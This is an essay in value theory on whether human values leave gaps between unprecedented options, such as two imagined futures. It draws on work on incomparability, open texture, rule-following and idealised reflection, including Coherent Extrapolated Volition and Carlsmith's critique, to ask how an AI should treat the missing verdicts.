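# Vagueness, incomparability and hard choices in evaluating unprecedented options

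## Options without precedent, and what it means for values to give no verdict

Value theory is the part of philosophy that studies what makes things good and how good things compare. One of its questions is whether every pair of options can be ranked by merit, or whether human values sometimes don't determine which is better. Philosophers have mostly discussed this using examples such as careers, works of art and holidays. The question also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because a sufficiently capable system could create or recommend ways of living that nobody has ever had to evaluate.

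In one such future, Long Lives, everyone lives for 1,000 healthy years with the psychology people have today, including the capacity for boredom, love and grudges. In another, Linked Minds, people live about as long as they do now, but they can share feelings and memories directly, so a daughter could have her mother's memory of giving birth to her. If only one of these futures can happen, and it would come to everyone, which is better?

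Many people will have no answer ready, and their silence can have quite different sources.

### Four reasons for having no answer

When a person's values give no verdict on an unprecedented option, the most likely reason is ignorance. Nobody knows whether a mind like ours would stay curious after seven hundred years, or whether people who could share their memories directly could still refuse an employer who asked to see them. Someone may withhold judgement until researchers find out, and the findings may then settle the matter.

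People may also disagree. Ana, who lost both parents early, is sure that Long Lives is better, and Ben, who has been lonely most of his life, is just as sure that Linked Minds is. Each has an answer, but their answers conflict, so they may need a vote or a bargain to reach a decision.

Values may also give no verdict because people have not thought for long enough. A person who heard of Linked Minds five minutes ago has not yet asked how it would affect solitude or tact, and could know every relevant fact and still need time to reach a conclusion. Some proposals would have an AI act on what people would want after ideal reflection, which is called their extrapolated volition. These proposals depend on further thought producing a verdict in most cases where people's values do not yet give one.

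The remaining possibility is that there is no answer to find. Even if everyone had the facts and had reflected as well as anyone could, it would not be true that Long Lives is better, that it is worse, or that the two options are equally good. A gap is a pair of options like this, and using the term does not presuppose that any gaps exist.

Several of these conditions can hold at once. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, accepts that people who face difficult decisions are usually ignorant of something relevant, but denies that their ignorance must be what makes the decision difficult. One way to separate the two is to imagine the missing facts supplied and see whether the difficulty goes away. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, does this with Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying at home with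 his mother. Even if the student could foresee exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, Wang expects the choice to stay hard, because he would still not know how to weigh one against the other. A minority of philosophers reply that he is still missing a fact, namely which option is better. The thought experiment cannot refute them, since it supplies only the ordinary facts, but it does show that forecasts of life in the two futures, however good, might not make the choice easier.

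The four conditions can be very hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose a poll makes 1,000 people choose between two futures, and 500 choose each. They may all have guessed because they lacked facts. They may be evenly split between people like Ana and people like Ben. They may have ticked whatever came to mind first, and would answer differently after a month's thought. They may have faced a gap in their values and ticked at random because the form had no third box. The result would also be the same if everyone knew the futures were exactly equal in value.

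Developers of today's language models collect much of their evidence about human preferences by having a model write two answers to a request and asking a person which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that the person usually has no way to report that she cannot compare the two answers. If she must choose anyway, she may choose at random, and she may reverse herself when she sees the same pair another day. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine that learns from her choices will then treat her as imperfectly rational, attributing to error what was really the absence of a preference. Asking her again would reveal the reversals but not their cause, since a careless or wavering person produces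 them too.

### Options, verdicts and rankings

An option is anything an agent could choose or bring about, such as a dessert or a future. A verdict is a true judgement that one option is better than, worse than, or exactly as good as another in the respect that matters. The definition requires truth because a person or program can state a preference even when no such judgement is correct.

The definition has to specify the respect in which options are compared, because the result depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of two careers that resist comparison for the sense of purpose they bring, although one is clearly better for financial security. Some respects do not apply at all, as with whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue. The two futures are easy to compare on length of life, where Long Lives is clearly better,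 and about as easy on closeness between people, where Linked Minds is. It remains open which future is better overall for the people who would live in it.

A ranking orders options through verdicts on pairs, with ties allowed, and is complete if it contains a verdict on every pair. Decision theorists usually take completeness as an axiom. For a person's preferences, it means that she can always say which of two things she prefers or that she values them equally. An incomplete ranking can still contain many verdicts. Someone with no verdict between Long Lives and Linked Minds may place both far above human extinction, and above a third future in which people live 1,000 years in constant pain.

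Length gives a complete ranking, because any two planks are either the same length or one is longer. If they are too close to tell apart, a finer ruler can settle the question. Careers seem different. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither life seems better, yet they do not seem equal either, because a slightly improved legal career would not obviously be better than the musical one (this is the small-improvement argument). It is also unclear what would serve as a finer ruler, since the person may already know both professions thoroughly.

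Trichotomy is the assumption that if two options are comparable at all, one is better, worse, or equally good. Nobody doubts this for planks. But if someone finds that none of the three relations holds between two careers, accepting trichotomy forces them to conclude that the careers are not comparable, while rejecting it lets them look for another way in which the careers compare. Chang, writing in the New Statesman (2021), criticized AI designers for assuming that values can be compared the way planks can. By her account, typical systems treat values as if they came in units, like inches or grams, and treat two options as equal whenever neither is better, so that a coin toss can settle the choice.

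A statement is indeterminate when no fact settles whether it is true, which is different from there being a fact that nobody knows. J. Robert G. Williams illustrates the difference in *Indeterminate Oughts* with two versions of a case. You may have promised at a party to vote for Mary as party president, and you now think Fred has the better policies. In the first version, you cannot remember what you said, so there is a fact to find out, and you could ask the other guests. In the second, you remember every word, but your words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly sober enough to bind yourself nor clearly too drunk to. You know everything that happened, and it does not settle whether you promised. Asking the guests now seems pointless, as does hoping for a particular answer. Williams adds that this impression could be misleading, because on one theory of vague words, promising and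 not promising are separated by a sharp line that nobody can locate. On that theory, you are merely ignorant in both versions.

A gap can arise from indeterminacy, since it may be neither true nor false that Long Lives is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that you promised. A gap can also arise because it is false that Long Lives is better, false that it is worse and false that the futures are equal. Both cases fit the definition of a gap, because none of the three judgements is true in either case. Many authors would call the second kind "incommensurable", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers use that word for things that people can rank but cannot measure in common units.

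### Why a powerful AI raises the question

People have always faced the kind of choice Raz describes, and they have mostly managed. Two things change when a capable AI makes or prepares the choice.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that people care about far more outcomes than they ever express an attitude towards, so a system that learns their values from their behaviour must extrapolate. A music service has to do this only for songs, and it has millions of listeners to learn from. The more outcomes a system can influence, the more it must evaluate, and there are no precedents to generalise from when an outcome has never occurred. People's judgements about lifespan come from lives of about a century or less, and their judgements about intimacy come from communicating through words and gestures. Futures in which people live far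 longer, or in which minds connect more directly, lie well outside that experience.

Novelty alone need not cause trouble, however, and de Font-Reaulx's main argument is an optimistic one. He is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values. His formula for such inferences is

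V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

The value V of an outcome o is its worth in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on that the person cares about. A flu vaccination, for example, is worth nothing in itself but is valuable because it prevents flu. An AI could use the same reasoning to work out that people would hate an unprecedented catastrophe, because it would destroy most of what they already care about.

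This settles many unprecedented options, so the claim that human values give no verdict whenever an option is new is too strong. Long Lives and Linked Minds are harder because each serves something people already value. The formula can carry that value over to the new case, but it requires a figure for how much several extra centuries are worth relative to a shared memory. A gap in human values would mean that no such figure is correct. The arithmetic would not reveal the gap, because V is a single number for each outcome, and one of any two numbers is larger unless they are equal. The calculation therefore returns an apparent verdict whatever figures are used.

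The other change is that such a system acts on what it calculates. Wang describes how a driverless car's planning software constantly compares candidate paths on safety, comfort, progress, position in the lane and energy use. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and takes the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that those weights express a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear how much risk; the weighted sum is used because the car needs some way to choose a path. An AI that chose between the two futures this way would act on a complete ranking even if the people affected had none. A slightly higher weight on length of life would lead it to produce Long Lives instead of Linked Minds.

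How much this matters depends partly on scale. *The Specification Trap* (2025) discusses Isaiah Berlin's thesis that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure, even for someone who understands them fully. If Berlin was right, a single scoring function for human values has to weight some of them arbitrarily, switch between inconsistent orderings, or leave some out. In an interview with Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang argues that forcing a ranking onto options that have none distorts human values, and that a system acting on the distortion at scale is misaligned. Much of her argument depends on the words "at scale", because an assistant that uses an arbitrary weight to choose one family's holiday does negligible harm, while the same weight applied to everyone's lifespan becomes a policy that nobody adopted. Chang now leads a project, funded by the British government,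 on how AI systems should handle such decisions. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes it in *The Parity Model* as a new framework for value-laden choices.

### Pick, call it a tie, or refer it back

Suppose an AI could bring about either future and reaches no verdict between them. It can pick, taking one without a reason to prefer it. It can record the futures as equally good and choose whichever has any small advantage. Or it can refer the decision back to people. Wang describes an example of referral from liver transplants in the United States. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing organs between regions, discarded every rule that another rule beat on all counts, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

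The sensible response depends on why the verdict is missing. If the AI merely lacks facts, picking gives up the chance to find the answer, and referral may only pass the question to people who know less. If Ana and Ben disagree, declaring a tie contradicts them both, since each thinks one future is better. If people have not finished thinking, the obvious course is to give them time if the decision can wait. In a gap, neither research nor waiting will produce a verdict, so the AI or somebody else must proceed without one.

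Even when values give no verdict, it matters why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if two options compare in some fourth way, beyond better, worse and equal, an agent may be justified in choosing either. If it is indeterminate how they compare, it may be just as indeterminate which choice is justified. Calling the options tied is a stronger claim than either of these. An AI that had recorded a tie would have to favour Long Lives if it offered 1,001 years instead of 1,000, whereas people who saw no verdict before might still see none.

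The right way to choose also depends on the stakes. Wang thinks a coin toss is entirely suitable for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but quite unfitting for Sartre's student. The two futures are surely closer to the student's case, which makes it attractive for an AI to refer the choice to people. But people facing a gap have no hidden verdict to report about which future is better, so the AI can only ask them to decide. On Chang's account, deciding in such a case consists in what she calls commitment.

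One argument would make this sorting unnecessary. In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, McCay warned that choices without a shared scale could become a serious obstacle to aligning powerful AI. A reader replied that an agent can ignore this possibility, because nobody can be certain that two options are incomparable. If they are, the agent has no reason to choose one over the other; if they aren't, it may have one, so it should act as though they were comparable. By this argument, an AI that thought Long Lives slightly more likely to be the better future, assuming one of them is better, should produce it. But the argument works only if the AI leans one way, and it may not when the options are this far from experience. The argument also assumes that incomparability leaves an agent with no reasons of any kind. Incomparability leaves no decisive reason for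 one future over the other, but there may still be a strong reason to let the people who will live in the future choose it, and an AI acting on a slight leaning would take that choice away from them.

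## Concepts that were never fixed for new cases

The words people use to evaluate options may be one source of gaps. People learn words such as "flourishing" and "consent" from ordinary lives, which may leave open how those words apply to someone who lives for 1,000 years or who remembers another person's wedding.

Friedrich Waismann's *Verifiability* (1945) introduced the term "open texture" for the way a word's meaning can leave new cases undecided. He was attacking a crude form of verificationism, the doctrine that a statement's meaning lies in the observations that would confirm it. Suppose someone tells you there is a cat next door, and you check by looking at the animal, stroking it and hearing it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Examining it more closely may not settle whether it is a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, because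 nobody has ever had to decide whether "cat" covers such a creature.

Waismann thought that precise definitions had the same weakness. Chemists could define gold by its spectral lines, but a substance might turn up that passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. He granted that such things do not happen, but they might, and a definition that separates gold from known metals and alloys does not settle whether this substance is gold. He concluded that most empirical concepts are "not delimited in all possible directions". Ogleznev (2022) recounts in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* that J. L. Austin made much the same point about a goldfinch that explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf, and that H. L. A. Hart later applied the idea to legal rules.

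In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say that a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object a such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P applies to a. They borrow the example of "mother" from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. The woman who produced the egg used to be the woman who carried the child, and normally she raised it too, so speakers never needed a rule for cases where these roles were separated. Medicine can now divide them among three women, and Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother.

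### How open texture differs from ambiguity and vagueness

"Bank" is ambiguous because it has two established meanings, and a speaker can remove any doubt by explaining whether she meant the river or the money. No such explanation was available for "mother" when the roles were first split between different women, because earlier speakers had not meant one role as opposed to another. One may become available later. Shapiro and Roberts observe that a community can decide the new cases, let the word acquire several related senses, or coin terms such as "gestational mother". Resolving open texture may therefore leave a word ambiguous.

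Vagueness is harder to separate from open texture. "Heap" and "tall" are vague because clear cases shade into unclear ones by small steps. Waismann treated "gold" differently because more accurate rules can remove vagueness. People can agree, for example, to draw the line for tall men at 1.835 metres. No such rule can cover every case for "gold", because nobody knows what unexpected cases will arise. He described open texture as "something like the possibility of vagueness", and Ogleznev defends the phrase by pointing out that the possibility of an error is not a kind of error. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) rejects that description and also finds that Waismann did not properly distinguish questions about what a word means from questions about what anyone can know.

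Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, admits that his own definition may not separate open texture from vagueness either. On some theories of vagueness, including one he has defended, neither use nor the facts determine whether a borderline heap is a heap, so "heap" satisfies the definition of open texture too. He suggests instead that cases of open texture typically come "out of the blue", whereas anyone can make a borderline heap by removing grains. But this is a difference in how people come across the case, and the indeterminacy itself could be the same. The difference may also depend on how quickly a technology develops. If engineers took a century to get from phone calls to shared moods and then to shared memories, people would meet Linked Minds at the end of a graded series, and "a mind of one's own" would look vague, but it would look open-textured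 if the same technology arrived in a week.

The distinction still matters in practice, because someone who writes instructions for an AI can set a threshold wherever she foresees a gradual transition, but not for a possibility she has not thought of.

### Value words in the two futures

Consent normally involves one person permitting another to do something, and it presupposes that each has wants of her own. Suppose that in Linked Minds a man who longs to move abroad lets his wife feel his longing as he feels it, and she then agrees to go. It is unclear whether she has consented, because sharing a feeling resembles both giving a moving speech, after which the listener can still consent, and drugging someone, after which she can't. The daughter who receives her mother's memory of giving birth raises a similar problem, because the memory includes the midwife. The mother could have described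 the midwife to anyone without asking, but would have needed permission to film her, and it is unclear whether sharing the memory is more like describing or filming.

Long Lives makes "flourishing" hard to apply for a different reason. A person who flourishes usually develops her abilities, loves other people and leads a coherent life. In a life of eighty years, these tend to occur together. A woman of 900 may have mastered forty trades, yet remember nothing of her first three marriages and care about nothing she cared about at thirty. Our use of the word does not obviously settle whether she has had one flourishing life or a series of shorter ones, or whether the difference matters.

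An unsettled word does not always produce a gap. If Linked Minds would be the better future whether or not the wife's agreement counts as consent, there is a verdict even though the question of consent is open. A gap arises only if one acceptable way of extending the word favours Linked Minds and another does not. Many applications of such words are also not in doubt. For example, nobody in constant pain for 1,000 years is flourishing.

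### Agreement on ordinary cases and divergence at extremes

Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, gives a reason to expect more of these open questions as options become more extreme. In research on happiness, Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when they rate how meaningful their lives are. Yet everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Children learn the word "happy" from cases like these, in which the ingredients of happiness rise and fall together, so the cases do not determine how much each ingredient counts. Two people could agree on nearly every comparison they make and not discover that their concepts differ until someone asks them to compare Finland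 and Costa Rica.

The statistical pattern behind this comes from Gregory Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*. Suppose there are two measures of how good a life is, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are jointly normal, meaning that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve, and their correlation r is 0.9. If a life scores x = 5 on one measure, its score on the other has

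expected value = r × x = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

standard deviation = √(1 − r²) = √0.19 ≈ 0.44

To reach 5 on the other measure as well, this life would have to beat its expected score by 0.5, which is about 1.15 of these standard deviations and happens roughly one time in eight. Also, for every life that scores above 5 on the original measure, about eleven score between 4.5 and 5, and around a quarter of those eleven will score above 4.5 on the other. So the best life by one measure is often not the best by the other. In a comment on *Why the tails come apart*, a reader reported running simulations in which the same case came top on both measures more than half the time only if the correlation exceeded about 0.95.

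This result alone is not very alarming. A life expected to score 4.5 is still far better than almost any other, so an AI that maximised the wrong measure would usually lose little. The result also depends on the shape of the distribution, as other readers noted. One gave the example of markets, where sectors that usually move separately fall together in a crisis.

Alexander concedes that the statistical picture understates how far moral views diverge. Utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, agree with religious believers that people should give to charity and not steal. But at the extreme, a utilitarian might convert all the matter in the universe into nervous tissue experiencing euphoria. A believer would think this an abomination, not just slightly less than the best outcome. Alexander compares moral outlooks to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track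 for several stops and then end on opposite sides of the map.

The two pictures differ over whether the correlation persists. The ingredients of a good life go together under the conditions in which people have lived so far, much as the roles of a mother did until medicine separated them. The scores for the two futures show how little past comparisons may reveal. Imagine an ordinary life that scores 6 for length and 6 for connection, and another that scores 3 for each. Someone who gives length a weight of 0.6 and connection 0.4 rates the better life 3 points higher, and so does someone with the weights reversed. They could make thousands of comparisons like this without discovering that they differ. But Long Lives scores 9 for length and 4 for connection, and Linked Minds 4 and 9, which gives:

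| Weight on length | Long Lives | Linked Minds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

If a whole community had learned to call one life better than another only from cases in which the two scores rise together, its use of "better" would fit both rows equally well.

A reader of Alexander's essay objected that people recoil from the extremes of several moral theories, and asked where the disgust comes from if they have no real moral system underneath. Painlessly exterminating all sentient beings and filling the universe with meaningless ones both seem evil. Another reader replied that gut reactions differ from considered judgements, and can be strong even where there is no considered judgement. The objection seems right that people's values cover more cases than the train map suggests. Still, people can recoil from two outcomes without having a view on which is worse, and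 many would not recoil from either Long Lives or Linked Minds. Alexander also limits his argument to those who think, as he does, that morality depends on what people have in mind when they use moral words. Anyone who thinks moral facts are independent of that can take the divergence as a sign that some people are wrong.

### Whether anything besides past use settles a new case

If past use does not settle how a word applies, something else still might, and a puzzle about arithmetic shows why ruling this out takes further argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the puzzle, which Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that he should have answered 5, because by "plus" he has always meant quaddition, which gives the same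 results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum he has ever done fits both rules.

If only past use could settle what a word means, nothing would make 125 the right answer, and the same reasoning would apply to every word. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". Some philosophers try to avoid it by appealing to how the speaker is disposed to answer, others by appealing to the simplicity of addition. Kripke argued on the sceptic's behalf that neither works. But anyone who accepts that 125 is correct cannot conclude that "flourishing" is unsettled just because past use didn't cover the new case. They need to identify some further difference between "flourishing" and "plus". One candidate is that people who have learned arithmetic all give 125 without hesitating, whereas competent speakers who knew everything about the two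 futures might well hesitate or disagree.

David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, proposed that the world helps to fix what words refer to. Some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, and more natural properties are more eligible as meanings. Blue is more natural than "grue", a made-up property that a thing has if it is green before a certain date and blue afterwards. So if a speaker's use of a word fits both, the word means blue, other things being equal. Lewis thought the same of objects. In his example, a cat called Bruce is easier to refer to than the cat-shaped chunk of assorted matter that is always a few steps behind him.

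This reply may undermine Waismann's own example. Scientists now define gold by its atomic number, and many philosophers hold that "gold" was always meant to refer to whatever underlying nature the samples share. On that view, chemistry would settle whether the radiating metal is gold, even though no speaker had considered the question. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject the view, but they note that it covers only worlds with natural divisions like ours.

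Naturalness probably helps less with value words. It rules out absurd candidates, such as a meaning of "flourishing" that reverses on a person's 120th birthday, but it does not obviously favour the growth of an individual over the depth of a life shared with others, because neither reading is contrived. Lewis made naturalness a matter of degree and let it trade off against other considerations, so two candidates could tie. A moral realist would need a separate argument to show that one reading matches a real property of flourishing. Philosophers also disagree about how much naturalness can settle. J. Robert G. Williams, in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2015), finds implausible commitments in Lewis's use of it, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* treats the slogan that meaning is use plus naturalness as a fallible rule of thumb.

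Another reply is that a concept's purpose can guide how we extend it to new cases. Shapiro and Roberts point out that cooks class tomatoes with lettuce while biologists class them with oranges, and that each grouping is right for its job. If the point of consent is to give people control over what happens to them, then the wife's agreement counts only if she could have shut out her husband's longing and could still have refused after feeling it. That is a plausible answer to a question nobody has had to ask, and purpose might settle many other cases that seem open. It gives less guidance when a concept has more than one purpose. People use "mother" both to trace inherited disease and to decide who looks after a child, and the two uses may pick out different women.

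The concept of "same size" in mathematics is a well-documented case. Two principles long governed how people compared collections: a part is smaller than the whole, and two collections are the same size exactly when their members can be paired off one to one. These principles never conflict for finite collections, but they do for infinite ones. The even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, yet every whole number n can be paired with the even number 2n. Mathematicians followed Georg Cantor in keeping the pairing principle, which yields an elegant theory. Shapiro reports that Paolo Mancosu has described a consistent alternative that keeps the part-whole principle, though it is somewhat awkward. The aims of mathematics gave good reason to prefer Cantor's theory, but Shapiro describes its adoption as a choice by the mathematical community. He adds that there may be no fact about whether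 such a choice changes a word's meaning or preserves it.

Purpose can therefore reveal what a word already covered, as it may with the wife's consent, in which case there was no gap. It can also give people reasons to extend the word in a certain way, and then the answer holds only once they have done so. Mathematicians can leave such a choice open and develop rival theories side by side, but people choosing between Long Lives and Linked Minds cannot have both. If their purposes support both readings of "flourishing", they would have to decide what the word is to cover before they could use it to favour either future.

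## Whether ideal reflection would produce a verdict

Someone who cannot rank the two futures today might be able to after learning and thinking more. If small groups tried both ways of living, a woman could spend ten years observing linked couples' quarrels and debating friends who disagree with her, and end up certain that Linked Minds is better. An AI that could predict this would have no reason to conclude from her present inability to rank the futures that her values leave the question open.

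Full-information accounts hold that something is good for you because you would want it for yourself if you knew what it would really be like. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) explains that J. S. Mill inspired these accounts with his test of asking people who are fully acquainted with two options which one they prefer for its own sake. Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Peter Railton are among those who later developed or endorsed them. The accounts appeal to informed desires because people's actual desires can reflect ignorance. A woman may be desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who would love pineapple may have no desire for it because he has never tasted it. On these accounts, the informed desire makes the option good, whereas a doctor's informed opinion is only evidence about what will cure you.

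### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, made this kind of idealisation a goal for a superintelligent machine. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it contains one, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

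In harder cases the AI starts with a model of a person's mind, say Fred's, and changes it in four ways. The modelled Fred knows more, thinks faster and is closer to the person Fred wishes he were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but the AI can see that Fred is acting out of hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. The extrapolation then leaves out the killing. The fourth change is that the modelled Fred has grown up further in the company of everyone else, so the AI predicts how people would influence one another over the years instead of what each would conclude alone.

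The AI does this for all of humanity and acts on the wishes that cohere. Coherence depends on how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one of 60 per cent.

Yudkowsky proposed three measures, which he called ad hoc, of how much to trust an extrapolation. Spread is the unpredictability of the result. If the model of Ben chose Linked Minds in half its runs and Long Lives in the other half, depending on whom he met, his volition would have a large spread. Muddle is self-contradiction. Ben's volition would be muddled if he would long for privacy in Linked Minds and for company in Long Lives. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long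 distance he could not understand it. If the extrapolated Ben chose Linked Minds for a reason that only someone who has shared a mind can grasp, the distance would be long even if every run of the model gave the same result.

All three weaken the case for "do this" much faster than the case for "don't do that", because, Yudkowsky argues, steering humanity into a narrow range of futures takes far more influence than keeping it out of one. He imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, the AI would need very strong agreement to give everyone Long Lives or Linked Minds, but much less to stop somebody else from imposing one of them.

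If spread and muddle are too great, the AI must not guess but leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. Where the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, the AI keeps options open and waits, which in effect refers those decisions back to people. Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building in rules on how much agreement an action needs, because such rules could make it too hard for people to improve on the programmers' initial design.

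Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, says the AI should leave alone any matter on which people's extrapolated wishes fail to agree. If people agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them from the machine and let them order their own pizza. If the wishes don't cohere on anything, the designers probably chose a silly way to extrapolate and should rethink it. Leaving disagreements alone is sensible for pizza, where each person can have what she likes, but it doesn't help with a future that everyone gets or nobody does. Arbital also considers a helper who can bring two people only one kind of juice and finds none that both like. It suggests bringing a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, with a coin flip to decide whose preference wins.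 The coin flip settles which juice to bring but doesn't show that either is better.

A large spread doesn't prove that there is a gap either, because the modelled Ben might keep making different mistakes about a question that has an answer. And there could be a gap even if the spread is small. If every modelled person heard about Long Lives first and grew attached to it, the runs would agree perfectly, but only because of the order in which they heard about the futures. Yudkowsky himself doubts that there is a grand moral theory for extrapolation to find. He expects that people will have to answer such questions "the hard way, by making the decision", and points out that they cannot ask their volitions for an answer if deciding is the only method they know.

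### Carlsmith's case against a privileged idealised self

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that there may be no single idealised self to consult. He was criticising idealising subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of that person would value it. He had treated this view as his best guess about the nature of value. He still thinks idealised selves make useful advisers, but he doubts that any of them should have the final word.

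His argument begins with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose code contains the goal of making paperclips. An engineer could give Clippy unlimited knowledge and check that the goal was still there. People instead have conflicting desires, habits and principles, which idealisation is meant to turn into settled values. Since they had no settled values beforehand, nobody can test an idealisation by checking whether it preserved them. A subjectivist can't test it against an independent truth about value either, because subjectivists deny that there is one. Yet some test is necessary, because a blow to the head can also change what people want without giving the new wants any authority.

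Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This galaxy Joe wants a universe of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which compute something the ordinary Joe has no concept of. The ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Joe would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but his agreement wouldn't show that the change had improved his judgment. Similarly, an altruist might learn that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist who was glad he had read it, without learning whether the novel offers insight or brainwashing.

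Something must therefore determine which procedure is right. Carlsmith considers whether the facts could do so, if the right procedure is simply to give people full information. But two copies of Joe who learned the same facts in different orders might end up with different values. The facts also don't settle how to resolve a conflict between two things he wants for their own sake, or how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. It is hard to see why complete knowledge of the world would settle what he should want if incomplete knowledge cannot.

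Joe could instead use whatever procedure he already endorses. But he may be as torn about procedures as about everything else, and it is unclear why his wish not to have a desire should overrule that desire. This option would also make him infallible about procedures, even though people do change their minds about how to reflect when they see what conclusions their method is leading to.

That leaves the procedure Joe would endorse after idealisation, which is circular in the same way as choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best system. Requiring that the procedure produce people who approve of it doesn't help, because effective brainwashing does that too. Joe could add checks, such as having ten copies of himself review every step for a thousand years, but he would then wonder why he had not used a hundred copies or a billion years.

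If several equally acceptable procedures disagree, there is no fact about which output is what Joe values. So reflection yields a verdict on the two futures only if every acceptable way of reflecting favours the same one. Reflection could make progress without reaching a verdict. Suppose it narrowed the permissible weights on length of life from 0.4–0.6 to 0.45–0.55. The ranking of the futures reverses at 0.5, so weights within the narrower range would still favour different futures.

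Carlsmith's other complaint is that the view makes people passive. Suppose Joe is fully informed and asks what he should do. Under the theory, he should do whatever he would do with full information. But he already has full information, and what he would do is try to do what he should. At some point he has to choose without consulting a further self. Carlsmith thinks that such choices partly create a person's values, and that they differ from arbitrary picking because they do not leave the person indifferent, though he admits he has no worked-out account of them. As he notes, the loop doesn't arise if the theory relies on desires that simply come over a person, so this complaint is less damaging to many full-information accounts than the one about indeterminacy.

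His conclusion also allows for much agreement among his idealised selves. None of the plausible ones would want him to spend his life eating bricks or torturing cats, even if they disagree about everything galaxy Joe finds interesting. That fits Yudkowsky's rule that prohibitions should survive an uncertain extrapolation better than commands.

### Whether one adviser could know both lives

An older objection is that the procedure, even if clear, may be impossible to carry out. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information approach unworkable. To compare two lives, an adviser needs to know what each is like from the inside, and may have to live them to find out. If she lives them one after the other, the earlier life affects how she experiences the later one. After eighty years of sharing her husband's feelings, she would experience Long Lives as a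 bereavement, but people who had never known anything else would not. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end, she has one judgement from inside Long Lives and another from inside Linked Minds, with no obvious way to combine them.

Connie Rosati raised a related problem, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. Some lives can be fully appreciated only by a certain sort of person. Someone choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of cheerful obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubted that people need to care what the adviser wants. For example, if a man hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary version of him is obsessed with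 it gives him no reason to order chocolate pie.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows the adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the objections apply to advisers who know everything about the options. An account could require less, such as knowing everything the person is capable of knowing. That would rescue the theory for most choices. But people wanted an adviser for options like Linked Minds, and people today may be incapable of knowing what it is like to share a mind.

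Another possible reply is that a theory of a person's good should be no more precise than her good is. If some well-informed versions of Ana would choose Long Lives and others Linked Minds, perhaps neither is better for her, in which case a theory that ranks neither above the other is correct. This is a fair defence of full-information accounts, but accepting it means giving up the hope that they would always supply a verdict.

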